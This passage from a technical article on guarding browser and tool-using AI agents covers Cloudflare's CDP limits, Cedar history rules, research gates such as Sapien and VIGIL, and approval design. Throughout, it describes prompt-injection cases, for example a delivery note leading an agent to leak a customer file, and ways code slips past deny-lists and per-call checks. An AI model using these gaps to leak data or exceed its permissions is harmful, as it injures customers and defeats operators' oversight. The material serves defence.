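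The main reason for the design is that code can do more in the browser than a fixed set of actions. Earlier Cloudflare documentation draws this contrast, describing code that can use all of CDP. Code can also require fewer calls to the model. A ten-step form may need ten calls if the agent uses separate commands, whereas one script can fill in the form, wait for the reply and return the result. The reduction is smaller when the page behaves unexpectedly, because the model then has to read the error and write another script.

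Cloudflare puts several limits around the code:

| Limit | What it prevents | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A new isolated program for each call, with no network access | The code can't contact a server directly | The browser can still contact servers |
| Seven refused CDP commands | The code can't close or crash the browser, or obtain the links through which a person controls it | Clicks, navigation and page scripts |
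| Optional hostname rules | The browser can't reach forbidden hosts | Any action the login permits on an allowed host |
| 60 seconds per call, by default | A call can't run indefinitely | Everything the code did before the limit |
| About 24,000 characters of results | The code can't flood the model with text | Sending data elsewhere through a page |

These limits confine automation code well. The code has no access to a server process with files and keys, as it would in Playwright's unsafe tool. But the limits barely restrict what the code can do through CDP. It can't send a web request itself, but it can tell the browser to run a page script that sends one with the user's login.

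Two of the seven commands are on the refused list because they could be used to send the others. `Target.sendMessageToTarget` passes a command on to a tab, and `Target.exposeDevToolsProtocol` gives a page access to CDP. Anyone who writes a deny-list for CDP has to look for commands that can deliver other commands or scripts, including `Runtime.evaluate`, which can run scripts in a page.

By contrast, Browser Use's *browser-execute* runs the model's CDP code "in-process", with the standard JavaScript functions available. An operator would have to sandbox that whole process to restrict file and network access to a comparable degree.

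### What Cloudflare's records contain

Cloudflare can record a browser session if an operator turns recording on. The recording captures input, navigation and changes to the page. A page script that changes an order through a background request might alter nothing on the screen, so an investigator would also need the server's log. Cloudflare keeps recordings for 30 days and limits each to two hours.

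A debug log lists recent CDP traffic within a call. The log is useful for fixing errors but unsuitable as evidence, because the model's code can clear it. The runtime should store the exact code and a copy of each CDP command somewhere the code can't reach.

The older tools recorded every CDP call in a durable log and could pause a script for approval, then resume it later by replaying the log. Replay required the script to make its calls one at a time and in a predictable order. `browserTool` doesn't pause. If a person has to log in or solve a puzzle, the agent finishes its turn and continues in the same browser afterwards.

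Stopping a script doesn't undo the changes it has already made, either. If a user stops a call after it has changed the addresses on 100 orders, those addresses stay changed. When a server interruption cuts a call short, Cloudflare's adapter for the Pi agent framework doesn't repeat it automatically, because a repeat might submit a form twice. The agent has to find out what the first attempt did.

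If a runtime sends all of a page's commands through one queue, a script that never finishes blocks every command behind it. To prevent this, OpenClaw's *browser evaluate cdp refactor* proposes running scripts over a separate CDP connection, outside Playwright's queue.

### Remedies and what they bound

| Remedy | Page script | CDP command | Automation code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No script command | Removed | Removed only if the runtime also withholds raw CDP | Removed only if the runtime also withholds code tools |
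| Reviewed templates | Limited to the reviewed operations | Limited if the template fixes the commands | Limited if the template fixes the code |
| Approval for each script | Limited by what the reviewer understands | The same | The same |
| Isolated context with typed functions | Limited to those functions | Limited if no function passes on raw CDP | Cut off from files and networks |
| Rules on network requests | Limited in what it can change on servers | Limited only for requests | Limited only if its own traffic meets the same rules |

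Removing script commands is the easiest remedy to verify. Particle Academy's *prism-browser*, a small browser package for agents, accepts no arbitrary JavaScript. Each action refers to an element that the package listed in a recent observation. If an action fails ambiguously, the package marks the result as in doubt rather than failed. The operator should also restrict navigation to ordinary web addresses, because some other kinds of address contain a script or open a local file. Without script commands, the agent needs more calls to the model and cannot do some jobs.

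Templates recover much of the speed for recurring jobs. They need the same protection as other contracts, including a signature over the complete script. Browser Use gives its agent a folder for saving and reusing scripts, which is convenient but lets the agent rewrite a script after somebody has reviewed it. Playwright's unsafe tool can load code from a file, so an approval screen that displays only the call might show a file name and none of the code.

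Each approval therefore has to cover the script's exact text, the page it runs on and the login it uses. Even then, a human reviewer faces the same difficulty as an automatic checker. A person can judge ten plain lines that act on order 4821, but will struggle with 200 lines that act on whatever the page contains.

"Isolated context" can mean either an isolated world or a sandboxed frame. Browser extensions often run scripts in an isolated world, where the script has its own variables but shares the page's content. This protects the script from functions that the page has replaced, but the script can still fill in and submit forms. Cloudflare's Code Mode runs the model's code in a sandboxed frame and gives it typed functions, such as one that returns only the text the user has selected. The gate can treat each function call as an interaction, but the functions have to check their own arguments.

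A runtime could add similar checks to Cloudflare's browser tool by inspecting each CDP command as the code sends it. This would work for opening an address, but a mouse click command gives coordinates without identifying the element being clicked, and `Runtime.evaluate` contains a whole script. The runtime would have to refuse `Runtime.evaluate` or accept only reviewed scripts.

Rules on network requests, such as ceLLMate's, don't require understanding the script. If the rules allow an address change only on order 4821, a script that loops over 291 orders will fail on the other 290. The rules don't cover effects inside the browser, such as a false address on the screen or text copied to the clipboard. They should run outside any browser that the agent controls through CDP, because CDP can change how the browser handles its traffic. A proxy outside the browser normally can't read the order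 number in an encrypted request, so the shop's server is the best place for this rule. For each task, the server could issue a login that can change only the order named in that task.

With that login, the shop could offer the fixed script for corrections and not allow arbitrary code. Its developers might still want an agent to explore the admin page for bugs, which suits Cloudflare's design. They could serve a practice copy through what Cloudflare calls an internal hostname, an address that only the agent's browser can reach, and empty the list of allowed public sites. The agent could then run any script against invented orders.

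## Checks over a whole task: history, changed conditions and human approval

A gate can check every interaction correctly and still let an agent leak a customer's file. Suppose the shop gives its support agent two more tools. The agent needs `read_customer_file` to find a customer's saved addresses and `send_message` to answer people who write in. A sentence in a delivery note could lead it to read customer 77's file and then send the contents to a stranger. Each call would pass its own check because only the combination is harmful.

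Wanger uses the same pair of actions, reading a confidential file and sending an email, to argue that a gate has to take a task's history into account. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a version with an extra step, in which the agent exports the data to a temporary file and then emails that file. Checking every interaction is therefore enough only if each check also covers the task's earlier actions.

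### A rule that looks back

The shop can stop the leak with a short Cedar rule:

```cedar
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"support",
  action == Action::"send_message",
  resource
)
when { context.history.read_customer_file };
```

The runtime sets the `history` value, which the shop added to the context. In Cedar, a matching `forbid` rule overrides any `permit` rule, so once the agent has read a customer's file, it can't send messages for the rest of the task.

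This also blocks a lot of ordinary work. After correcting order 4821, the agent should write to customer 77 to confirm the new address, and it may need to ask the courier to hold the parcel. The rule forbids both. Nearly every correction starts with reading the file, so in practice the rule switches messaging off. An exception helps:

```cedar
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"support",
  action == Action::"send_message",
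  resource
)
when { context.history.read_customer_file }
unless {
  context.tool_input.customer_id == 77 &&
  [77].containsAll(context.history.customers_read)
};
```

The agent can now write to customer 77 if it hasn't read anyone else's file. This works only if `send_message` takes a customer number and looks up the contact details itself. The agent still can't write to the courier, but the shop could add a tool that takes an order number and sends the courier a fixed request, which can't include anything from a file.

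Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, published by Cloudflare, generalises this kind of rule into a mechanism called the Trust Ratchet. An operator lists in advance which events remove which abilities, and the agent can regain a lost ability only in a newly authorised task. In its example, an accounting agent that has read a company's ledgers can no longer contact the payment processor or the vendor's support desk, though it can still post its summary to the finance team.

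An agent may have several calls running at once. If the gate approves a message while the file is still loading, the new restriction may arrive too late to stop the message. Silverlock's design therefore withholds the file's contents until every component that enforces the policy has confirmed the restriction. A broad rule will refuse harmless actions along with harmful ones. The design allows for this and uses those refusals as evidence for improving the policy for later tasks.

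### How history reaches the gate

OATS describes the history available to the gate as a context that grows with each action:

Cₙ = Cₙ₋₁ ∪ {aₙ, oₙ, δₙ}

Here aₙ is the latest action, oₙ is its output, and δₙ is facts the runtime derives from them, such as how sensitive the data is. The context must include the original request (if any), the earlier actions and the sensitivity of the data. If the sensitivity is unknown, the runtime assumes the highest level by default. The action history also includes refused proposals, so a rule could pause an agent after three of its proposals have been refused.

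These requirements are hard to reconcile with another part of OATS, which bars the gate from receiving natural language, because users' requests and much of what tools return are natural language. A designer can work around this by using ordinary code to extract the facts the rules need, such as the order number on the support ticket, and keeping the full text in the journal.

One of the derived facts is a measure of how far the agent has drifted from the request:

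d(r₀, aₙ) = 1 − cos(embed(r₀), embed(aₙ))

An embedding model turns the request r₀ and the action aₙ into lists of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The cosine compares the directions of the two lists. It is 1 (a distance of 0) when they point the same way and 0 (a distance of 1) when they are at right angles.

The distance between an action and the request is a poor guide to harm. "Change the address on order 4822" is probably very close to a request about order 4821, although it would redirect a stranger's parcel. Looking up the courier's holiday timetable is further away and harmless. For this sort of reason, Wanger treats the distance as advisory, so it can prompt a request for approval but shouldn't be the only ground for an irreversible refusal. Wanger adds that an attacker might find harmful actions that score as close to the request, and that nobody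 has tested how well the measure resists this.

Version 1.1.0 of OATS includes a plan to test 50 sequences in which each step is individually permitted. The headline results Wanger published with version 1.3.0 don't include a figure for these sequences.

### Forbidden combinations and budgets

In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) describes a gate that enforces a list of action pairs that must not occur together in one session. The list might pair "read" with "send outside the company". Muruaga proves that if every harmful outcome requires at least one listed pair, no sequence the gate admits can produce a harmful outcome. This holds because the earlier action of a pair is already on record when the gate checks the later one, so the gate refuses it.

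The proof assumes that the list is complete, the list stays fixed during the session, and the gate admits one action at a time. Completeness is the hardest to achieve. The full list blocked every attack in 544 data-stealing cases from the InjecAgent benchmark, but 39.9 percent of the attacks succeeded when Muruaga removed a single pair from the list.

Checking for forbidden pairs of actions also misses some longer sequences. An agent can read a file, write its contents somewhere harmless and send them on through an internal channel without using a forbidden pair. Muruaga therefore adds ordered sequences of three or more actions. The lists are fairly short, with three to nine pairs and at most eight longer sequences in each area tested.

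The gate also enforces six budgets, which the agent can't change:

- how many times one agent may delegate to another
- the total estimated reach of the damage its actions could do
- the number of irreversible effects
- the sensitivity of the data it touches
- how far it may combine different domains
- the cost of computing

In one test, an agent with a budget of two money transfers tried a third, and the gate refused it. The shop could set a budget of one address change, which would stop a loop over 291 orders at the second change. The budget wouldn't stop the agent from using its one change on the wrong address.

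For a stricter test, Muruaga used 609 combinations of a task and an attack from AgentDojo, another public benchmark. The test software inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate one, so the outcome didn't depend on whether the model resisted the attack. Every attempt to send data or money out failed, but 18 other attacks succeeded. In 14, the attack used the same kind of action as the task, and in the other four, the list lacked the relevant pair.

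Across 949 combinations, the share of users' tasks that agents completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gate blocked every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person who approved those actions.

Some of that loss comes from the same problem that the shop's first rule had. Muruaga's gate can lift the ban on a pair of actions when the declared task explicitly covers both, such as reading a file and writing to the customer. That lets the work continue, but it makes a leak possible again unless another check limits the recipient. The gate also starts each session with an empty history, so it doesn't stop an agent that reads in one session and sends in the next.

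### Rules about order and values

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks whether steps happened in the right order and concerned the same thing. Its main example is a driving system in which an agent estimates the camera's motion and must validate the estimate before using it. In one recorded run, every call looked normal by itself, but the agent validated only the final output and never the estimate.

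The shop has a similar problem with address 302, which is safe to use only if it belongs to the customer who placed the order. Suppose a separate tool, `check_owner`, tests this. The rule would be that every address change needs an earlier successful check of the same address number:

change(e) ⇒ ∃ e′ ≺ e : check(e′) ∧ e′[address_id] = e[address_id]

The symbol ≺ means "earlier than". A check of address 303 doesn't satisfy the rule for address 302, and a list of forbidden pairs couldn't express this distinction. VIGIL gives the recorded events and the rule to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. If they can't, VIGIL blocks the pending call and identifies the step at fault.

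Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule. It caught 69 of those and wrongly flagged 8 of the 80 harmless runs. AgentSpec and Progent, two systems that judge each action as it is proposed, caught 34 and 40. A language model that read the whole record caught 48. On AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL had almost no advantage over the language model.

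One of VIGIL's errors came from its rules, which a language model drafts from written instructions. The model turned a limit on bulk calendar changes into a limit on all of them, so VIGIL flagged the rescheduling of a single meeting. In another case, a script wrote an archive and deleted the original file without the required integrity check in between. VIGIL missed this because both steps happened inside the script and never appeared as events. A history check can't catch a missing step when a single tool call performs several actions without recording them separately, and `execute_js` would cause the same problem.

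Rules that require a later step are weaker still. The runtime can't detect that the agent has broken a reasonable rule like "Confirm every address change with the customer" until the task ends, and by then the address has already changed.

Abaev and colleagues' system learns rules instead of relying on people to write them. It records which tool an agent uses after which during a trial period, and afterwards treats any other path as invalid. This suits repetitive jobs, but it will reject rare legitimate paths. If the enforcer checks only neighbouring steps, it may also accept a sequence that nobody has observed. For example, one harmless run might read a customer file and then check the stock, while another checks the stock and then sends a message. The enforcer would then allow an agent to read the file, check the stock and send a message, which could leak the customer's data.

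### Sapien: a policy written for each task

The right restrictions depend on the task. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, point out that sending money is appropriate when a user asks the agent to pay a refund but theft when the user asks for an inbox summary. Sapien, developed mainly at Google, has a language model write a new policy for each request. The model receives the user's prompt and the tools' documentation but no emails, web pages or other outside content. Ordinary code then enforces the policy on every tool call.

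A policy describes permitted sequences of calls. Suppose an employee asks the agent to send order 4821 to customer 77's saved work address. In Sapien's notation, the policy could be:

```text
list_addresses(customer_id=77)@saved .
change_address(order_id=4821, address_id=PREDICATE(is_work))
```

```python
def is_work(address_id):
    return any(a["id"] == address_id and a["label"] == "work"
               for a in saved.result)
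```

The dot means "then", and `@saved` stores the result of the call. The agent must list the addresses first, and may then change only order 4821, only to an address labeled as work in the list, and only once. The model that wrote the policy didn't know the address number, so it wrote a test that the runtime applies when the number becomes available.

Tasks often contain several jobs that the agent can do in any order, so Sapien has to track more than one possible account of the agent's progress. If the user wants an invoice forwarded and a question from Bob answered, both jobs start with searching the inbox, and the first search might belong to either. Sapien tracks both possibilities, each with its own stored results, and drops one when a later call rules it out.

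Some requests can't have a complete policy in advance. For "Do the tasks on my to-do list", the initial policy permits only fetching the list, and Sapien generates the rest from the list's contents. This is an exception to the rule that outside content is kept from the policy writer. Tiffany and colleagues justify it because the user chose to delegate to that list, but it means anyone who can edit the list can write part of the policy.

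Sapien assumes the prompt comes from a trusted user, but the request to correct order 4821 comes from a customer's message. If the shop passed that message to the policy writer, injected text could shape the policy. The prompt should therefore come from an employee or from a fixed template filled with the order number on the ticket.

#### What the evaluation found

Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with four models on AgentDojo's 97 short tasks and on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 longer tasks with more than 600 tools. They ran all the Toolathlon tasks with Gemini 3.8 Flash and a sample of 20 with all four models. For comparison, they also tested agents with no policy and agents with a simple list of permitted tools generated for each task.

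They didn't measure how often injected text fooled the agent. They assumed that an attacker already controlled it completely, then worked out whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. The table gives the share of attacks that each policy ruled out:

| Test | No policy | List of tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks per model | 0% | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
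| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, one model | 0% | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon sample, 40 attacks per model | 0% | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

A list of tools does well on AgentDojo because many of its attacks need a tool that the task doesn't. The Toolathlon attacks, which Tiffany and colleagues wrote themselves, use the task's own tools, so the order and arguments of calls matter much more. The shop's case is closer to these attacks, since a thief would use the same `change_address` tool as the customer.

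In more than four-fifths of the attacks that remained possible, the harm lay in the meaning of a file or message that the agent was permitted to write, for example a walking route that leads a student through a construction site. In such cases, Sapien can query a language model with a narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. The evaluation assumed that an attacker would always fool that model. Even if the model is fooled, the rest of the policy still applies, so these questions can only make the policy stricter.

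Agents completed slightly fewer tasks with Sapien. On AgentDojo, they finished one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than with no policy. On the Toolathlon sample, they succeeded in 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 with no policy. Failures often occurred because the policy writer guessed wrong about unseen data. For example, one policy required "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

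Sapien made tasks slower, however. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without a policy. AgentDojo tasks averaged 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, and 12 to 62 without a policy. Most of the extra time goes into writing the policy, so a shop that makes the same kind of correction every day would do better to write one template and fill in the numbers each time.

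### When conditions change after the check

Each check reflects conditions only at the moment it runs. Between the gate's decision and the update, the parcel for order 4821 may leave the warehouse, or the customer may send a different address. A web page whose buttons change after approval has the same time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of such flaws in language-model agents. Its benchmark contains 66 realistic tasks in which an agent checks something external, such as a file or a service's reply, that may change before the agent uses it. It tested three countermeasures: rewriting the prompt, monitoring for changes in state, and fusing tools so that less can happen between the check and the use. Together, they reduced the share of flawed runs from 12 to 8 percent. The remaining flaws suggest that the operations themselves need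 protection. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), later work found the same race condition in ten open-source browser agents and on many real websites.

Each of Muruaga's approval tokens, like the grants that Wu and colleagues tested, works only once and only for one exact action, including its target and parameters. The tokens also expire and are valid in only one session. In tests, the gate rejected tokens that broke any of these rules.

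An approval also has to cover the whole request. Silverlock gives the example of DPoP, a standard that ties an access token to a key held by the caller. Its proof covers a request's web address and method but not its body, which might contain the shop's order and address numbers. The runtime therefore has to protect the body separately.

An action can exactly match its approval and still go wrong. Suppose an employee approves "order 4821, address 302" after reading that address 302 is 12 Mill Lane. If somebody then edits the saved address, the approved numbers stay the same but the parcel goes elsewhere. The approval should also include the address text or its version number.

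The strongest remedy is to repeat the check inside the operation that makes the change. If each order has a version number that goes up with every edit, the shop can write:

```sql
UPDATE orders
SET address_id = 302, version = 8
WHERE id = 4821 AND version = 7 AND status = 'in warehouse';
```

If anything on the order has changed since version 7, or the parcel has left, the database updates no rows and the agent has to read the order again. An edit to the saved address wouldn't change the order's version, so the shop would have to check the address separately or copy the approved address into the order.

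### Retries and withdrawn permission

Suppose the parcel for order 4821 goes missing and the shop authorises one replacement. The agent calls `send_replacement`, gets no answer and tries again. An idempotency key would let the warehouse recognise an exact repeat, but Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent, unlike an ordinary program, may change the arguments, split the request or switch to another tool when it retries. If the first call succeeded and the agent then creates a new order at a price of zero, the warehouse receives a different key and the customer gets two parcels.

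The runtime should therefore attach the key to the decision, such as "one replacement for order 4821", and require that key on every tool that can carry out the decision. Similarly, when several agents work on a task, the limit should apply to all of them together. Zhou and Zhang describe two purchasing agents that may each buy one item for a task that needs only one, so they can buy two items without either agent exceeding its own limit.

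Their remedy is a shared record on which an agent reserves part of the limit before it acts. Checking what remains and reserving part of it must be a single step, or two agents could both reserve the last item. After a timeout, the reservation stays in place until the service confirms what happened, because the item may already be on its way.

Withdrawing an agent's permission has different effects depending on how far an action has got:

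| Stage | Effect of withdrawing permission |
|---|---|
| The runtime hasn't sent the request | The runtime can block it |
| The runtime has sent it and had no reply | Retries stop, but the original may still take effect |
| The service has finished | The change remains until somebody reverses it |
| The agent has read some data | Further reads stop, but the agent still has its copy |

An operator who cancels a task during a timeout therefore still has to ask the warehouse about the original request.

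### What one approval covers

Products differ widely in how much a single approval covers. GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, a beta feature, lets an administrator set each tool to Always Allow, Always Ask or Always Deny. Under Always Ask, a card appears for each call, showing the tool's name, a description of the action, and buttons to approve or reject it. A project can tighten its group's rules but can't loosen them. If the rules repeatedly fail to load, the agent gets no tools.

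The default approval setting needs testing. In GitLab's table, agents ask before they write or delete anything, but the same documentation lists Always Allow as the default for a tool with no rule at any level.

Mastra's *Tool approvals and permissions* documents a similar choice of allow, ask or deny in a framework for building agents. It can apply to one tool or to a whole category, such as reading, editing or executing. When a request appears, the user can approve it, decline it or allow the entire category for the rest of the session. In the shop, these answers would have very different consequences:

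| Scope of the approval | What the agent may then do |
|---|---|
| One call | Make this change to order 4821 |
| One tool for the session | Change the address on any order |
| One category for the session | Use every other tool in the category, perhaps including refunds |

The table assumes that no other rule limits the agent. With the Cedar rule for order 4821 still in force, a session-wide approval would save clicks without letting the agent do anything the rule forbids. A runtime should therefore keep enforcing its policy on approved actions.

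Categories also depend on somebody sorting the tools correctly. Mastra's example code sorts them by name, putting a tool in the editing category if its name contains "write" or "delete", in the executing category if it contains "execute", and otherwise in the reading category. `change_address` and `send_message` would both count as reading, so a developer who copied the example and allowed all reading would never get a prompt for either.

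### How often to ask

The argument for asking a person to approve every risky step is that people can judge things a gate can't. Most of the attacks that Sapien couldn't rule out depended on the meaning of some text, and an employee who compares the proposed address with the customer's message may spot a mismatch that no rule would catch. Approval also allows legitimate work that the gate would otherwise block. In Muruaga's tests, the simulated approver recovered 5.3 of the 13.9 percentage points lost to the strict gate, though it approved every request.

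Silverlock argues that approving every step leads to "fatigue and reflexive clicking", and recommends reserving approvals for decisions that warrant them. In an invented but plausible example, the shop corrects 200 orders a day and each correction needs five approvals. Employees then face 1,000 requests a day, which take nearly three hours at ten seconds each. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, one arrives about every ten days, after employees have become used to clicking Approve on thousands of harmless requests.

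Asking for approval less often isn't safer by itself, though. In tests by Zverev and colleagues, SOPGuard asked for far fewer approvals than SPIDES and let through more than half of the attacks that SPIDES blocked. Before reducing approvals, an operator has to make the actions that will run without them safe, using narrower tools, a sandbox or a login that works for only one order.

Zhou and Zhang suggest grouping the calls that carry out one decision and reusing an approval while its conditions hold. For the shop, one approval of the decision "send order 4821 to this address" can cover looking up the order, making the change and confirming it to the customer. The approval should lapse if the order or the address changes. A refund is a different decision and needs its own approval.

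The shop can also ask for human approval only when a person's judgment would help. If the customer picks an address that has been in their account for years, an employee can add little, and the checks on ownership and order number are enough. A new address on an expensive order should be confirmed, with the old and new addresses shown side by side. An employee may not know whether the change is right, so the shop should ask the customer, using contact details that were on file before the message arrived.
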